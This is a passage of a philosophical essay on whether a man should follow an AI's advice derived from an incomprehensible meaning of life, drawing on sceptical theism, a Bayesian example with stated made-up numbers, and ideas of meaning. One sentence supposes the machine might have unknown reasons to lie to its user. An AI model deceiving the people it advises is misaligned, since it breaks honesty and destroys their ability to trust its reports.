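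The two results are compatible, because choosing an adviser is different from reacting to advice already given. Together they suggest a risk with X. The captain might prefer a machine whose reasons he shared, but once he had an answer, he might accept it without understanding it, as long as it didn't sound absurd. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) also warns that people who let machines make their moral decisions may lose the ability to make their own.

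### Reasons that only God knows

Religious believers have long faced a similar problem. In *Divine Ineffability*, Bennett-Hunter (2015) notes that the idea of a God beyond description is integral to Christian mysticism. In the Book of Job, a good man loses his children, wealth and health. When he demands an explanation, God asks where he was when the earth was made, and never tells him why he suffered.

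Philosophers have used this thought to defend belief in God. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn trapped in a forest fire, which lies in agony for days before it dies. Nobody can see any good that required this suffering, so Rowe concluded that there probably was none, and that a perfectly good and powerful God would have prevented it. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that if God's understanding is as far beyond ours as a parent's is beyond a month-old baby's, we shouldn't expect to see God's reasons even if they exist. This reply became known as sceptical theism because it combines belief in God with scepticism about whether humans can judge what God has reason to allow.

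A common objection is that unknown reasons could excuse anything. If the fawn's death might serve some good beyond our understanding, so might a murder, and perhaps nobody should try to prevent one. Erik Wielenberg added that God might also have unknown reasons for deceiving people, in which case believers couldn't rely on what God had told them. Likewise, if the captain thinks X could justify any advice from the machine, he should also wonder whether X could justify the machine's lying to him.

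Sceptical theists can answer part of this, because they claim only that failing to see a reason is poor evidence that there is none. That blocks Rowe's conclusion, but it gives nobody a reason to do anything, because unknown considerations might count against an act as easily as in favour of it. A person who asks others to do something terrible for unknown reasons needs separate evidence that those reasons exist, and for a machine that evidence would have to come from its track record.

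Suppose the machine tells the captain to stop visiting his dying sister, and says only that this follows from X. Before hearing it, he would have put the chance that this was right at 1 in 10,000. The machine recommends 99.9 percent of right actions and only 0.1 percent of wrong ones. (All these numbers are made up.) On the total-evidence approach, the chance that the advice is right is now

(0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09,

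or about 9 percent, so he should keep visiting her. On the preemptive approach, he would set aside his own reasons and leave her.

But the objection still has some force. If the machine recommended only one wrong action in a million, the same calculation would give about 99 percent, and he would have to take the advice very seriously. To be 95 percent confident that its error rate was that low, people would need to test it on about three million actions they knew by other means to be wrong, in cases much like this one, and see it recommend none of them. A machine is unlikely to be tested that thoroughly on questions about dying sisters, so in practice the captain can keep trusting his own judgment when advice horrifies him.

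### The captain and X

Suppose the machine instead gives him three pieces of advice that follow from X. He should teach a young person to handle a boat, make peace with the brother he hasn't spoken to for eleven years, and carry one stone across the river every Sunday.

He could do all of this tomorrow without any idea what X is, but he would have to go back to the machine whenever something changed. If his pupil moved away, he wouldn't know whether to find another, and if the river froze, he wouldn't know whether to carry the stone over the ice.

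Whether he could endorse the advice is a separate question, and the answer differs for each piece. He can easily see why teaching someone to handle a boat would be worthwhile, but his reasons have nothing to do with X, and a good friend might have told him the same. He may resent the advice about his brother at first. If he follows it and they sit talking until midnight, he may see for himself why it was right, much as Sliwa's beginner learns to read an X-ray. He could not endorse the advice about the stones itself, only his decision to trust the machine.

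The stones resemble the punishment of Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who has to roll a rock up a hill forever. Philosophers often use him as a model of a meaningless life. Yet people do find meaning in practices whose purpose they can't explain. Jewish tradition distinguishes commandments with an obvious point, such as the ban on theft, from *chukim*, whose reasons people may never know, such as the ban on wearing wool and linen woven together. Many observant Jews keep the *chukim* gladly, because doing so expresses loyalty to God and connects them with their ancestors and one another. The captain has no such community and may feel no loyalty to the machine, but he might grow fond of the Sunday crossing, and people on the bank might begin to wave.

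If he did come to love it, a subjectivist would say his life had become more meaningful, whatever X was. An objectivist would say so only if carrying the stones was worthwhile, and the machine's reliability would be some reason to believe it was. On Thomas's view, it would matter whether the man could make sense of what he was doing. He could explain that he carries the stones because a very wise machine told him to, but that is a thin explanation for something he does every week.

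Researchers could test how much the mention of X contributed. They could give the same three pieces of advice to a thousand retired people, tell half of them that the advice followed from X, the meaning of life, and ask everyone a year later how meaningful their lives felt. If the half who had heard about X found their lives more meaningful, that would show that *believing* in an unknown meaning helps people, but not that X itself made their lives meaningful, since they might have felt the same about a word the researchers had made up.

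The captain could have a good year either way. He would have a pupil and a brother, and would understand why he was glad to have them. But if the pupil asked him why he carried the stones, he could only tell her to ask the machine, and she wouldn't understand its answer either.
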